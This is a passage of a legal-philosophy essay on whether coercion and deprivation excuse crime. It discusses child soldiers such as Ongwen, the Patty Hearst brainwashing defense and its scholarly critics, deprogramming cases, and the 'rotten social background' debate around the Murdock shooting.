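Mark Drumbl, a law professor and one of the scholars who advised the ICC's judges in Ongwen's appeal, argues in *Reimagining Child Soldiers in International Law and Policy* (2012) that advocates for child soldiers have oversimplified them as passive and faultless victims. He points out that most are adolescents, and that many join without being abducted, to earn money, find protection or get away from home. Once they are in, some try to avoid hurting civilians and others are crueler than their orders require. Drumbl regards their freedom as limited but real. Instead of more criminal trials, he wants truth commissions, reparations and local rituals, where young fighters can admit what they did and their victims can hear it.

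Crane describes a meeting that supports Drumbl's view, though Crane does not intend it to. At a school in Sierra Leone, a student stood up and mumbled that he had killed people, was sorry and had not meant it. Crane hugged him, said that of course he had not meant it, and forgave him. But people forgive those they think are to blame. If the boy bore no responsibility, there was nothing to forgive, and his apology was a mistake. It seems more respectful to take the apology seriously, as Crane did by forgiving him, than to tell him that he had nothing to apologize for.

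Defenders of a fixed age line can accept some of this. Their best reply is that courts are bad at determining which 16-year-olds had a real choice years earlier. A hungry orphan who walks into a rebel camp has volunteered only in a limited sense. The psychiatrists' dispute over Ongwen also suggests that it would be hard to assess the maturity of thousands of young fighters. If courts refuse to try children, the crimes need not go unpunished, because courts can still convict the commanders who used them.

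These are good reasons not to put children on trial, which Drumbl does not much favor either, but they don't justify telling former child soldiers, or the people they hurt, that no child was responsible for anything. The Paris Principles, guidelines that many governments endorsed in 2007, instead call for treating accused children primarily as victims and "not only as perpetrators", which allows that they can be both.

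### Release and return instead of trial

The main alternative to trial is a program of disarmament, demobilization and reintegration. Children hand over any weapons and leave the armed group. Many stay in a care center while staff trace their relatives, then go home to schooling or job training. In some places, families and elders hold cleansing rituals.

From 1988 to 2004, the psychologist Neil Boothby followed 39 men whom Renamo, a rebel group in Mozambique, had abducted as boys. Ongwen's lawyers quoted his conclusion that "none of them are truly free from their pasts", but Boothby also found that most had become productive and caring adults. People can therefore live decently despite lasting distress, and their distress does not show that they still hold the armed group's values. Since all 39 went through the same rehabilitation center, the study cannot show how much the center helped.

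Christopher Blattman and Jeannie Annan studied young men in northern Uganda, many of whom the LRA had abducted as boys. Because the LRA took boys fairly indiscriminately, comparing those it abducted with those it didn't gives an unusually good estimate of abduction's effects. The abducted men had nearly a year less schooling and earned about a third less than the others. Psychological distress was concentrated among men who had been through severe violence, whether or not they had been fighters.

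In Sierra Leone, Theresa Betancourt and colleagues found that former child soldiers whose communities became more accepting of them grew less depressed and more confident. Those who had wounded or killed people became more hostile over the two-year study.

These findings suggest that many children can leave an armed group and live peacefully without punishment. They are also evidence against the idea that captivity fixes a child's values for life. But most of the Ugandan abductees had spent far less time in the LRA than Ongwen's 27 years, so the studies are a poor guide to how release would have affected someone like him.

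### What an age limit stands in for

Courts use age limits as a substitute for things that are hard to measure, including maturity, dependence on adults for food, safety and beliefs, and the lack of any way out. Crane retells a former captive's story about having no way out. Rebels told fifteen boys to stand in one line if they wanted to join and in another if they wanted to go home. All fifteen chose to go home. The rebels accused them of sabotage and carved the initials of rebel groups into their chests to stop them from escaping. A 25-year-old man among them would have had no more choice than the boys did.

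In peacetime, people usually become more mature, less dependent and freer to leave home at around the same age, so age is a reasonable proxy for all three. In an armed group, a captive may mature while his commanders still control everything he needs and kill anyone who tries to escape. The ICC's age limit therefore protects a 17-year-old who joined willingly and could have left from prosecution, but not an 18-year-old who has spent half his life in captivity. Ongwen tried to solve this problem by stretching the meaning of "child" and claiming that he was still a child soldier as an adult.

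A better solution would be to ask directly whether the person was dependent and had a chance to leave. The Caucus on Children's Rights in the ICC described some proposals that would have made the age of responsibility a presumption, which evidence about the individual could probably overturn. Courts could extend such a presumption past 18 for someone who grew up in captivity, until he had a realistic chance to leave. That might have helped Kwoyelo with his earliest crimes, but it would have done little for Ongwen, because the judges found that he could have left.

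## Patty Hearst and the brainwashing defense

Unlike Dominic Ongwen, Patricia Hearst was an adult when an armed group kidnapped her. She was a 19-year-old university student who had had time to form a character, and her lawyers argued that captivity had overridden it. This defense failed at her 1976 trial, which remains the best-known attempt to use brainwashing as a defense to a crime.

### From hostage to bank robber

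On 4 February 1974, members of the Symbionese Liberation Army (SLA), a small revolutionary group in California, forced Patty Hearst out of her apartment and drove her away in the trunk of a car. They kept her blindfolded in a closet. Her family owned a newspaper empire, but according to Ferzan, in *Patty Hearst Reconsidered* (2018), the kidnappers had no coherent plan for her. They considered trading her for two jailed SLA members, then made her parents fund a large food giveaway, but still did not release her.

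On 3 April, Hearst declared in a recorded message that she would stay and fight under the name Tania. On 15 April she helped the group rob a branch of the Hibernia Bank in San Francisco. Nine days later, in another message, she mocked the idea that anyone had brainwashed her. In May, an employee of a sporting goods store in the Los Angeles area wrestled an SLA member, Bill Harris, to the ground for shoplifting. Hearst opened fire, which allowed Harris and his wife Emily to escape. Six other SLA members died the next day in a battle with the Los Angeles police.

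Hearst stayed in hiding for another sixteen months and joined other radicals. The parents of one of them suggested taking her home, but she declined. The radicals bombed police buildings and robbed a second bank, where one robber's gun went off and killed a customer. When the FBI arrested Hearst in September 1975, nineteen months after the kidnapping, she raised a fist and gave her occupation as "urban guerrilla." She stopped talking this way after she began meeting with her lawyer, F. Lee Bailey.

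A federal jury convicted Hearst of the Hibernia robbery in March 1976, and she received a seven-year sentence. President Jimmy Carter commuted it in 1979, when she had spent less than two years in custody, and President Bill Clinton pardoned her on his last day in office in January 2001. Neither decision included the finding she had sought from the jury, that she was not to blame.

### What the experts told the jury

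Federal law had no brainwashing defense, so Bailey had to plead duress. He called three experts on captivity and mental pressure. The prosecutors tried to exclude them, arguing that a psychiatrist could not know whether anyone had physically forced Hearst to rob the bank. The judge let them testify because he thought her treatment as a captive might bear on whether she had the necessary criminal intent, and that most jurors knew too little about such treatment to judge it without help.

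Louis West told the jury that the SLA gave Hearst a role and that she did whatever it required, including cleaning a shotgun. *Conceptualizing Coercive Indoctrination in Moral and Legal Philosophy* quotes his testimony that for her "it was to be accepted or to be killed". Martin Orne had looked for signs that she was faking and reported that her answers were very different from those he would expect from someone putting on an act. Robert Jay Lifton, who had studied the indoctrination of prisoners in China, said that people who have suffered physical and psychological abuse become extremely eager to comply in any way that helps them survive.

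The prosecution's experts described Hearst as someone who had needed little persuading. Joel Fort said she was independent, strong-willed and unhappy with the life ahead of her, and that the kidnapping had almost freed her from it. Harry Kozol called her a rebel in search of a cause who had belonged to the SLA "in spirit, without knowing it" long before she met its members.

Kozol's claim is very hard to test because it attributes to Hearst an allegiance that even she was unaware of. Many students in 1974 were restless and angry with their parents, but very few robbed banks, so rebelliousness alone is unlikely to explain why Hearst did. It might explain why the SLA's ideas appealed to her more than they would have to another hostage, but it doesn't show that she would have adopted them without being confined in a closet.

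The prosecutors also had a present that Hearst had kept from Willy Wolfe, one of two SLA men who she said had sexually assaulted her. After his death, she had recorded a message calling him gentle and beautiful. A paralegal in the prosecutors' office argued that no woman would carry around a memento of a man who had raped her. But affection for a captor does not disprove abuse. *Losing Your Head in the Washer* (Emory, 2010) describes the 1973 bank robbery that gave Stockholm syndrome its name, in which robbers strapped dynamite to four hostages and held them for 131 hours. The hostages afterwards defended the robbers and feared the police. Hearst's apparent affection for Wolfe did, however, make it harder for her lawyers to claim that she had acted only out of fear.

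### Fear or conversion

The defense needed the jury to believe that Hearst was terrified when she entered the bank. A plea of duress fits someone of sound mind who hates what she is doing but gives in to a threat. Coercive persuasion, the term many psychologists preferred to "brainwashing", changes what the victim wants. If the SLA had converted Hearst, she robbed the bank because she believed in the revolution, and nobody had to threaten her. If she was only pretending to believe, she was a frightened hostage who could plead ordinary duress, and her defense didn't need the theory of brainwashing.

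The defense's claims of fear and sincere conversion therefore undermined each other. Evidence that Hearst had really become Tania made it harder to argue that she acted out of fear. But if she was still Patricia underneath, it was natural to ask why she hadn't run away during sixteen months in hiding. West's testimony leaned toward fear, but Bailey also had to explain the recordings and the clenched fist, which made her look like a sincere believer.

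The two accounts can describe successive stages of captivity. A captive may begin by obeying to stay alive, find that pretending is exhausting, and end by believing. Emory points out that duress is a poor fit for such cases because most American jurisdictions require an immediate threat, and the crimes usually come after the early weeks in which the captive was threatened. She would treat brainwashing as a form of insanity defense, where the timing of the coercion doesn't matter as long as its effects persisted at the time of the crime.

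That solves the problem of timing, but it doesn't fit the traditional insanity test, which requires a disease of the mind that leaves the defendant unable to understand what she is doing or to know that it is wrong. A converted revolutionary knows that she is robbing a bank and that the law forbids it, but she thinks the cause justifies it, as do many revolutionaries who were never held captive. Lawyers for Lee Boyd Malvo, the teenage gunman in the 2002 Washington sniper shootings, argued that indoctrination had made him legally insane, and a jury convicted him too.

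*Conceptualizing Coercive Indoctrination* offers a better defense for Hearst in particular. Several legal scholars hold that duress can excuse a person who reasonably but mistakenly believes that she is under threat. Captivity could lead a hostage to believe, sincerely but falsely, that her captors or the police will kill her if she tries to leave. This defense still bases the excuse on fear, and it explains why Hearst did not take chances to escape that look obvious from outside. But it would cover only the crimes she committed out of fear, not any she committed because she had come to share the SLA's aims.

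### Delgado's proposal

By the late 1970s, no reported English or American case had accepted brainwashing as a defense. In *Ascription of Criminal States of Mind* (1978), the law professor Richard Delgado proposed a brainwashing defense that did not depend on fear or illness. He started from mens rea, the guilty state of mind that most serious crimes require. He accepted that a victim of thought reform may commit a crime knowingly and even enthusiastically. But he argued that the guilty mind was not her own, because her captors had superimposed their intent on her, and that the law should therefore attribute it to them.

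Delgado defended the idea by comparing it with existing doctrines that relieve a person of liability in similar settings, and he offered criteria for deciding when intent has been transferred. On his theory, a defendant has to show that the intent behind the crime began with her captors, that they instilled it through thought reform, and that she acted on it. Their influence alone is not enough, and neither is brutal treatment if she robbed the bank for reasons she already had. If the jury believed Kozol's testimony, Hearst's defense would have failed on this point.

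The notion of transferred intent is hard to make sense of. If a doctor tricks a nurse into giving a poisoned injection, only the doctor intends to kill, and the law can treat the nurse as his innocent instrument. But Hearst knew that she was robbing a bank and meant to do it. If the SLA's leaders gave her that intention, both she and they had it. Saying that the intent belonged to her captors therefore has to mean that it should not count against her because of how she came to have it. That is the historical view of responsibility, and it needs an argument of its own.

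Dressler (1979), in *Professor Delgado's Brainwashing Defense*, attacked this weakness. As Ferzan summarizes his reply, the defense was both too broad and too narrow. If somebody indoctrinated a man into caring about the environment and the man then killed polluters, Dressler thought the origin of his belief should not relieve him of responsibility for the killings. And if an implanted belief does excuse, Dressler saw no reason to limit the excuse to coercive indoctrination, since poverty, childhood abuse and many other events also give people beliefs and desires they did not choose. Like Morse, he thought a law that accepted outside causes as an excuse would have to excuse everyone, and in his subtitle he accused Delgado of "courting a determinist legal system".

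Delgado published "A Response to Professor Dressler" in the same 1979 issue of the Minnesota Law Review. His theory offers an answer to the charge of determinism. It excuses a defendant because the intent came from another person who wanted the crime committed, not because the intent had a cause. Poverty also causes crime, but not through a person who wants the crime committed, so a court could accept the defense and still convict nearly every defendant. However, this answer depends entirely on the captor's purpose, and it is unclear why that should matter so much to the captive's blame. Delgado's later writing also gives Dressler some support, because in 1985 Delgado argued that courts should consider a defense for severe social deprivation.

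Ferzan sharpens Dressler's challenge with the case of Angela DeAngelis, one of the SLA members who died in Los Angeles. She had been a head cheerleader in suburban New Jersey who helped raise her sisters after their mother died. At college she learned from a magazine that friends of her father were in the Mafia. She took up street theater, moved to San Francisco and became a revolutionary. Ferzan asks why DeAngelis's beliefs were any more her own than Hearst's, since DeAngelis did not choose her upbringing or the people who impressed her.

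Unlike Hearst, DeAngelis was never locked up. She could hear other opinions, drop her new friends and go home, and she had years to do it. Michael Moore, a legal philosopher whom Ferzan cites, suggested defending Hearst on the ground that she had lacked a "fair chance" to fit the new beliefs into her character or reject them in light of her other beliefs. This defense is more promising than Delgado's transferred intent because it explains why the closet matters without excusing everyone who has an unchosen belief. It also grows weaker with time. Hearst robbed the Hibernia Bank ten weeks after the kidnapping, when she had had almost no chance to think for herself. By the second bank robbery, she had been free to walk away for months.

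Dressler was sympathetic to some mitigation in such cases, but not to a complete excuse, so his conclusion is close to Levy's.

### Robinson's questions and the prisoner from Minnesota

The most detailed attempt to state workable conditions comes from Robinson, in *Indoctrination and Social Influence as a Defense to Crime*, an article he wrote with Lindsay Holcomb. They asked law students to rank real cases of indoctrination from less to more blameworthy and looked for what lay behind the rankings. They arrived at five questions:

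1. Was the offender indoctrinated?
2. Should the offender have resisted the indoctrination?
3. Did the indoctrination cause the offense?
4. Should the offender have returned to his earlier beliefs before committing the offense?
5. Even with the implanted beliefs, should the offender have resisted committing the offense?

Their draft statute turns these into three requirements: indoctrination, a causal connection, and a crime that the law could not reasonably expect a person in that position to avoid. The third requirement answers much of Dressler's objection. The man who kills polluters may have acquired his views from someone else, but a court can still expect a person with those views not to commit murder. Robinson's earlier article contained the core of this idea. It would excuse only people whose experience forced on them beliefs and values that drove them toward the crime, and who could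 not reasonably have been expected to resist.

On these questions, Hearst has a fair case for the first robbery. She had not sought out the SLA, and it is hard to blame a blindfolded teenager for failing to resist her kidnappers' arguments. Her case for the later crimes is much weaker, because a court could reasonably expect her to have reconsidered once she was living among people who would have let her leave. Ongwen would face the same difficulty.

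Robinson's main evidence that the public would welcome such a defense is its reaction to Richard Tenneson, a Minnesota farm boy who volunteered to fight in Korea and was taken prisoner. His Chinese captors singled him out as vulnerable and tried to convert him with abuse and rewards. When the war ended, he refused to go home. The Army court-martialed some of the soldiers who had gone over to the other side, and Robinson reports that people protested so fiercely that Army prosecutors sometimes carried guns to court and used the back entrance. The Justice Department declined to prosecute the later cases that fell to it because it expected jurors to feel the same way.

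These protests are the basis for Robinson's warning that courts may lose moral authority by convicting such offenders. They are evidence that ordinary people think a coerced conversion reduces blame, but they may reflect pity for young men who had endured starvation and cold at least as much as a judgment about responsibility. The men's offenses were also mostly propaganda, whereas Hearst carried a gun into a bank. Her jurors were ordinary people too, and they convicted her after hearing three eminent experts describe what captivity does to a person. Robinson acknowledged that the law's long refusal to recognize the defense suggests limited popular support for it.

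### How well did it work on prisoners?

The word "brainwashing" entered English in the early 1950s through the journalist Edward Hunter, who was trying to explain why American prisoners in Korea seemed to be turning communist. The Chinese program they went through was called *szu-hsiang kai-tsao*, or ideological remodeling. Emory gives a common summary of its stages. The captors attack the prisoner's sense of who he is until he breaks down. They lead him to connect his guilt with his old beliefs, then offer him a way out and build a new identity around new beliefs.

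Indoctrination in the camps had modest results. Chinese and North Korean forces captured about 7,100 Americans, of whom roughly 2,700 died in captivity and 4,400 came home. Only 21 refused to return, including Tenneson, or about one in 200 survivors. Some of the 21 may have stayed because they feared punishment for informing on other prisoners. Far more men cooperated in some way, for example by signing petitions or making broadcasts. A study for the Army classed about 15% of returning soldiers as collaborators, 5% as active resisters, and the rest as somewhere in between. The psychologist Edgar Schein, who interviewed men on their way home, concluded that the camps had been much better at getting prisoners to comply than at changing what they believed.

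These figures count against the view that captors can reliably instill new values in an adult, and fear explains them better than conversion does. The historian Elizabeth Hillman, whose study of the courts-martial Ferzan discusses, found conditions so brutal that it was almost impossible to separate disloyalty from doing what was necessary to survive. Hillman still finds the core of the brainwashing explanation convincing, and Ferzan objects that this confuses two different pleas. A man who signs a petition to get food has something close to a duress defense, which he would lack if he signed because he had come to agree with it.

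A method that rarely works may still have worked on a particular person. Its low success rate does affect whether that person should have resisted. If nearly every prisoner held out, a prosecutor can argue that Tenneson could have done so too, much as the judges compared Ongwen with other abducted children. But captors choose the people who look easiest to convert, and an eighteen-year-old is not obviously at fault for being easy to convert.

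### The evidence in later trials

The next important American ruling on expert evidence concerned religious groups. In *United States v. Fishman* (1990), a defendant in a California fraud case claimed that the Church of Scientology had used influence techniques on him that affected his ability to form criminal intent. He wanted the psychologist Margaret Singer and the sociologist Richard Ofshe to testify as experts. The judge excluded their testimony because he found that the theory behind it, at least as applied to religious groups, had not won general acceptance among scientists in the field. General acceptance was the test courts then used for new scientific evidence.

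Nobody had kidnapped Fishman, so the ruling in his case leaves more room for experts in a case like Hearst's. The idea that a church can overpower a person's will by talk and social pressure is much more contentious than the idea that a kidnapper can do it with armed threats and confinement. *Contemporary Uses of the Brainwashing Concept 2000 to Mid 2007* (2008) describes a bitter dispute over the same issue, with professional reputations at stake on both sides. Some scholars denied that brainwashing has any scientific validity, while others found the concept useful for describing intense programs of indoctrination.

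In 1993 the Supreme Court told federal judges to assess expert testimony by considering whether the theory is testable, whether other experts have reviewed it, how often it gives wrong answers and whether the field generally accepts it. This change has not made testimony about brainwashing much easier to admit, because nobody knows the error rate of a diagnosis of conversion, and no ethical experiment could establish one. A 2023 amendment to the federal rules also stressed that the side offering an expert must show that the testimony is more likely than not to be reliable.

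Psychiatry, by contrast, has moved slightly toward recognizing brainwashing. Since 2013 the American manual of mental disorders has listed identity disturbance caused by prolonged and intense coercive persuasion among its examples of dissociative disorders. An expert witness can now cite that label, but it does not prove that a defendant lost the capacity to understand or control what she did. A 2016 review of American appellate cases found no defendant who had won an insanity acquittal on the basis of involvement in a cult.

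### Deprogramming

The idea that captors can change a person's beliefs by force can seem to justify rescuers in using force to change them back. In the 1970s, American parents began hiring "deprogrammers" to do this to adult children who had joined new religious movements. A team typically seized the convert, held him in a house or motel room and argued with him for days, often with the help of former members, until he renounced the group.

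Some courts were sympathetic at first. Judges in California made parents the temporary legal guardians of their grown children to allow deprogramming, until an appeals court stopped this in 1977. In 1980, Minnesota's highest court refused to hold parents liable for falsely imprisoning a daughter whom they had tried to remove from a religious group. She had resisted for several days and then seemed to cooperate. The court treated her later cooperation as consent and thought the parents had believed in good faith that the group had impaired her judgment.

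The reasoning is hard to reconcile with the theory the parents acted on. If people who give in after days of confinement and pressure have not really changed their minds, then the daughter's agreement to her deprogramming should count no more than her conversion. If such agreement does count, her conversion should count at least as much, since the group hadn't locked her in.

Courts became less tolerant of deprogramming, roughly because an adult who is not mentally incompetent has a right to choose a religion that her parents think absurd, and judges could not protect that right while letting private citizens imprison people for exercising it. Prosecutors won convictions against deprogrammers for kidnapping or false imprisonment. In 1995 a federal jury awarded nearly five million dollars to Jason Scott, a young Pentecostal whose deprogramming had failed. The jury held the Cult Awareness Network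 partly responsible, and the verdict helped to bankrupt it. Families mostly turned to "exit counseling", which the convert can leave at any time.

Ferzan also asks what should be done with a convert who has committed crimes. If the SLA turned Patricia Hearst into Tania, most people would feel that the right response was to bring Hearst back. Yet a judge sentencing a man who became violent through poverty and abuse does not usually feel bound to restore the better person he might have been, and anyone who thinks offenders should get what they deserve will want to punish him as he is. Ferzan suggests the only difference may be that people already knew who Hearst was and could picture the person they wanted back, while nobody has met the man the offender might have become in a kinder home.

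### Did the right person stand trial?

Ferzan reads Delgado and Dressler as arguing about whether Tania was responsible for what Tania did. She asks instead whether the woman in the courtroom was the person who robbed the bank, if Hearst had turned into Tania and then back into Hearst before the trial.

She approaches it through the philosopher Derek Parfit, who held that a person survives over time through psychological links such as memories, intentions, beliefs and character traits. These links can be many or few, so a person can be more or less closely connected to who they were ten years ago. Parfit concluded that a convict who is now only weakly connected to the person he was when he committed the crime deserves less punishment, and perhaps none.

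Ferzan thinks it matters which links survive, not just how many. She imagines two people caught twenty years after their crimes. Alex has changed in almost every way, but he remembers his crime and still has the traits that led him to commit it. Betty is much the same as before, except that she now directs her desire for power to good ends. Betty has kept more links to her earlier self than Alex has to his, yet Alex seems the better candidate for punishment. Ferzan would therefore have a court first ask whether enough links survive for the defendant to be the same person at all. If they do, the court would then ask whether the defendant still has the traits that made the offender deserve punishment. A defendant who has lost those traits could have what Ferzan calls an identity excuse.

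Ferzan requires a change so deep that the defendant can no longer identify with the person who acted, and she expects this to be very rare. Saying that a crime was out of character is not enough. She considers the objection that criminals could plan to escape punishment by changing their personalities, and answers that, on Parfit's view, a planner who changed enough to qualify would not survive to enjoy the escape.

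In Ferzan's view, Hearst clearly fails the first inquiry. She could not claim that somebody else had robbed the bank, because she remembered her time as Tania and little time had passed. The evidence on the identity excuse is mixed. When the recordings came out, her mother said that the SLA had killed Patty. Her father, told that she was fully committed to the group, said he wasn't surprised because she had always been a rebel. If he and Kozol were right, the traits that led to the crime predated the kidnapping and probably remained afterwards.

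Ferzan's excuse depends on what the defendant is like at trial, not on how she came to commit the crime, so it does not require brainwashing or coercion. Kathy Soliah, who took part in the second bank robbery, lived a law-abiding life in Minnesota for two decades before the police found her. Nobody had forced her into the movement, but her claim to be a different person was far stronger than Hearst's. A convert who remained loyal to his captors, as Tenneson did when he refused to go home, could not use the excuse, although he may have the strongest claim to have lost his prior self.

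It also makes a great deal depend on the date of the trial. In September 1975 Hearst was still calling herself a guerrilla, and within months she was telling a jury that she had acted out of terror. Jeffrey Toobin, whose history of the case Ferzan relies on for the facts, thinks she was never brainwashed but adapted sensibly to whoever had power over her, first the SLA and then her lawyers. A less cynical reader can still doubt that her whole character vanished and returned so quickly. The speed of the change suggests that much of her prior self was there throughout, including on the morning of the robbery.

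## Benjamin Murdock and the rotten social background defense

Joshua Dressler warned that if courts excused Patty Hearst for beliefs her kidnappers gave her, they would have no good reason to refuse the same excuse to someone shaped by poverty. Benjamin Murdock's lawyers had already tried a similar argument in 1969. They said that growing up in a poor black district of Los Angeles had left him with no real choice about how to react when a white man insulted him, though nobody had abducted him or set out to change his beliefs.

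### The shooting in the hamburger shop

In the early hours of 5 June 1968, five Marine lieutenants in white dress uniform and a woman friend stopped for food at a hamburger shop in Washington, D.C. All six were white. Murdock, who was black, was sitting at the counter with Gordon Alexander and Cornelius Frazier, who were also black. Judge David Bazelon set out the evidence in the D.C. Circuit's 1973 appeal ruling, *United States of America v. Gordon Alexander*.

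Alexander exchanged stares with one of the lieutenants and, on his way out, invited him to step outside. A second lieutenant answered with a racial slur, and Alexander drew a revolver. Murdock had already left, but he came back in, drew his own gun and emptied it at the group. He killed two of the Marines and wounded a third Marine and the woman. As the three men drove away, Murdock fired Alexander's gun three times from the car window, at the shop door and at people in the street.

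Murdock testified that the Marines were coming at him fast and that he thought they would kill him. The survivors said the Marines were unarmed and had not been advancing. A jury convicted him of two second-degree murders and four assaults. The slur could not reduce the murders to manslaughter, because legal provocation had to be something that might make a reasonable man lose control, and insulting words alone never met that standard.

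### What the jury heard about his childhood

Murdock's lawyers then pleaded insanity at a separate hearing. Their main witness was Dr. Williams, a psychiatrist at Howard University's medical school who had examined him twice. Williams traced Murdock's troubles to his childhood in the Watts district, where his father deserted the family and he grew up with little money, love or attention. He described Murdock as preoccupied with the unfair treatment of black people and convinced that a racial war was coming. Williams thought the insult had probably set off an irresistible impulse to shoot.

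Williams was sure that an abnormal mental condition had substantially impaired Murdock's control over his behavior, but he was just as sure that it was not a mental illness, a term he kept for people who have lost touch with reality. The legal test in Washington was broader, covering any abnormal condition of the mind that substantially affected the defendant's mental or emotional processes and substantially impaired his control. Murdock's lawyer therefore had to persuade the jury to ignore his own expert's definition of mental illness but believe the rest of the expert's testimony. The government's psychiatrist unintentionally gave the lawyer some help by testifying that Murdock overreacted to possible physical threats and saw them as greater than they were.

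The trial judge thought the defense was appealing to the jurors' sympathy. He told them to consider whether Murdock had an abnormal condition of the mind at the time of the offense, not "whether or not a man had a rotten social background". The jury rejected the insanity plea, and Murdock received a sentence of twenty years to life.

### Bazelon's dissent

The appeals court upheld Murdock's convictions in 1972, with Bazelon dissenting. Bazelon thought the instruction had in effect told the jury to disregard Murdock's background. He argued that jurors who did so could hardly judge Murdock's state of mind, since every witness traced his problems at least partly to that background. Judge McGowan replied for the majority that the instruction stated the law correctly. The trial judge had admitted all the evidence about Murdock's childhood and never struck it, although he did strike a psychologist's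 testimony at the same hearing.

McGowan was right about the wording of the instruction, but Bazelon's worry about its effect is reasonable. A juror who hears that a subject is of no concern may well stop thinking about it. McGowan himself wrote that nobody could have objected if the judge had added that the jury was free to consider all the evidence.

Bazelon also thought that terms such as "mental disease" distracted courts from the question that mattered, whether the defendant was able to make any meaningful choice. If Murdock's upbringing controlled his reaction as completely as schizophrenia can control a patient's, Bazelon saw no logical reason to treat the two men differently. But an acquittal might have led to the release of a man who could kill again. A defendant acquitted as insane went to a psychiatric hospital, which could hold him only if mental illness made him dangerous, and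 no psychiatrist had suggested that Murdock was insane in the ordinary sense.

Bazelon saw four options and disliked all of them. Courts could keep the defense illogically narrow and send men like Murdock to prison, or they could acquit and release them. They could also stretch the definition of medical treatment to cover "re-programming" these men's behavior in a hospital, or detain them simply for being dangerous. He feared that treatment or detention on these terms would spread to poor people who had committed no crime, since anyone whose upbringing had made him dangerous would qualify.

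Bazelon did not go as far as choosing a new defense in his dissent, though later writers often treat it as a call for one. He insisted that courts admit they were making a choice. He also hoped that trials examining defendants' backgrounds would teach the public about the causes of crime, and perhaps convince people that reducing violence required redistributing income.

### Delgado's case for a defense

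In *Rotten Social Background* (1985), Delgado agreed with Dressler that a childhood in a ghetto can limit a person's choices much as indoctrination does, but he took this as a reason to consider excusing both rather than as a warning.

Delgado gathered evidence from social science and medicine that severe deprivation contributes to crime. For example, studies had found more crime among people whose income was too low for a minimally healthy life and among people on welfare. He explained the link with a theory developed by the sociologists Robert Merton, Richard Cloward and Lloyd Ohlin. According to the theory, American society encourages everyone to expect success but allows only some people to achieve it, and the anger of the rest often leads to violence. Unemployment, bad housing, poor schools, family breakdown and racism add to the frustration. Delgado also quoted the criminologist Norval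 Morris, who wrote that a bad social background is statistically more likely to produce crime than psychosis is.

These findings are about groups. Delgado acknowledged that not all poor people break the law, and a jury can't tell from a correlation whether Murdock was able to stop himself from shooting. The evidence supports spending money on poor neighborhoods much better than it supports acquitting a particular defendant.

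The defense Delgado had in mind could take several forms. A deprived defendant might show that he lacked the capacity to understand or control what he did, as in an insanity plea. He might show that his circumstances at the time left him no fair choice, as in duress. Or he might admit his guilt and argue that society had no right to punish him after neglecting him. Michelman, in *"RSB," the Social Contract, and a Bridge Across the Gap*, explains that Delgado wanted both to fit such evidence into existing defenses and to establish a separate, named defense of deprivation.

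Delgado granted that arguments based on society's fault rest on controversial political premises and have no clear limits. He called the need to protect society from dangerous criminals a plausible reason for refusing the defense, but thought it might matter more not to punish someone who never had enough opportunity to become an autonomous adult. Like Bazelon, he had to ask what should happen to a defendant whose defense succeeded. In 2011 he conceded that consistency with settled criminal law was not the proposal's strong point.

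### Morse's reply

Stephen Morse had opposed the idea since 1976, when he debated it with Bazelon in a law review. He accepted that poverty and crime are correlated but denied that poverty causes crime, because some poor people obey the law, some rich people break it, and crime often rises when the economy improves. This is not a strong argument, since smoking causes lung cancer even though most smokers never get it. Morse's philosophical argument is much better, because it would hold even if poverty did cause crime.

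Morse imagines a writer who turns on her desk lamp as evening comes. The growing darkness caused her to do it, but she could have sat in the dark, and nobody would deny that she was responsible. He argues that causation cannot distinguish the people we excuse from the people we blame if all human acts have causes, or if none do. Some people reply that only some behavior has causes, which Morse dismisses as wildly implausible.

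He thinks people deserve an excuse if they are incapable of rational thought through no fault of their own, or if they face a choice so hard that nobody could fairly expect them to choose differently. To illustrate the first condition, he compares a terrorist who plants a bomb for political reasons with a person who plants one because she believes it will magically bring peace on earth. Both acts have causes and neither is compelled, but only the second bomber might have an excuse, because her reasoning has broken down. Likewise, children lack responsibility because they are not yet fully rational, not because their acts have more causes than those of adults.

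This answers the comparison with psychosis that Delgado took from Morris. The law excuses some psychotic offenders because psychosis destroyed their grasp of what they were doing, not because psychosis leads to crime. A rotten background could lead to crime far more often than psychosis does without destroying that grasp.

Morse is also suspicious of the irresistible impulse that Williams described. Even experts disagree about what it means for an act to be involuntary in this sense, and Morse thinks most such claims are better understood as claims about irrationality. However strong Murdock's anger was, the question would then be whether he could see what was happening and recognize a reason not to shoot.

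None of this refutes Bazelon's dissent. Bazelon asked whether Murdock had a meaningful choice, and did not claim that a crime is excused just because it has a cause. Morse would also excuse someone who had no meaningful choice. They disagree mostly about how often deprivation takes that choice away, which Morse thinks is rare.

### Two brothers with the same childhood

Suppose two brothers grow up in the same poor, violent and neglectful home. Years later, in separate incidents, each shoots an unarmed man who has insulted him. The older brother sees every angry stranger as an attacker. When the man shouts at him, he is certain he is about to die, and he cannot correct this belief even though the man is standing still with empty hands. The younger brother knows he is safe. He is furious, understands that killing is wrong, and decides that the man deserves it anyway.

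The same upbringing helped cause both shootings. On Morse's account, only the older brother has a claim to be excused, because he could not respond to the most obvious reason not to shoot. A man from a loving home who misread threats in the same way after a head injury would have an equally good claim. A bad childhood therefore does not excuse by itself, though it can be valuable evidence. Jurors are more likely to believe the older brother was terrified if they know what happened to him as a boy. If the younger brother had instead shot someone because a gang was about to kill his sister, he could argue that he faced a hard choice, and his childhood would again be irrelevant.

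Inside the hamburger shop, Murdock may have resembled the older brother, since psychiatrists for both sides described a man who reacted far too strongly. The shots from the car are harder to explain that way, because by then nobody was insulting him or coming toward him. The jury could reasonably conclude that he was angry but able to control himself.

The younger brother is the more difficult case for Morse. Suppose everyone he knew as a child taught him that a man who lets an insult pass is worthless. He can understand the reasons against killing, but they influence him less than they would someone with gentler parents. He is responsible under Morse's test, and that seems right. But a defender of the historical view, such as Cyr, can agree that he is responsible and still think he is less to blame.

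### Verdicts between guilt and acquittal

Part of the difficulty is that trials offer few verdicts between full guilt and acquittal. According to Johnston and Leahey's *Psychosis, Heat of Passion, and Diminished Responsibility*, most American jurisdictions recognize only one partial excuse, for killings in the heat of passion. In *Excusing and The New Excuse Defenses*, Morse (1998) proposed a general partial excuse. A defendant who showed that his rationality was diminished, or that he faced a hard choice, could be found "guilty but partially responsible". The older brother might receive this verdict if the jury thought his judgment was badly impaired but not absent. *Imperfect Insanity and Diminished Responsibility* proposes a similar verdict only for people with a mental disability.

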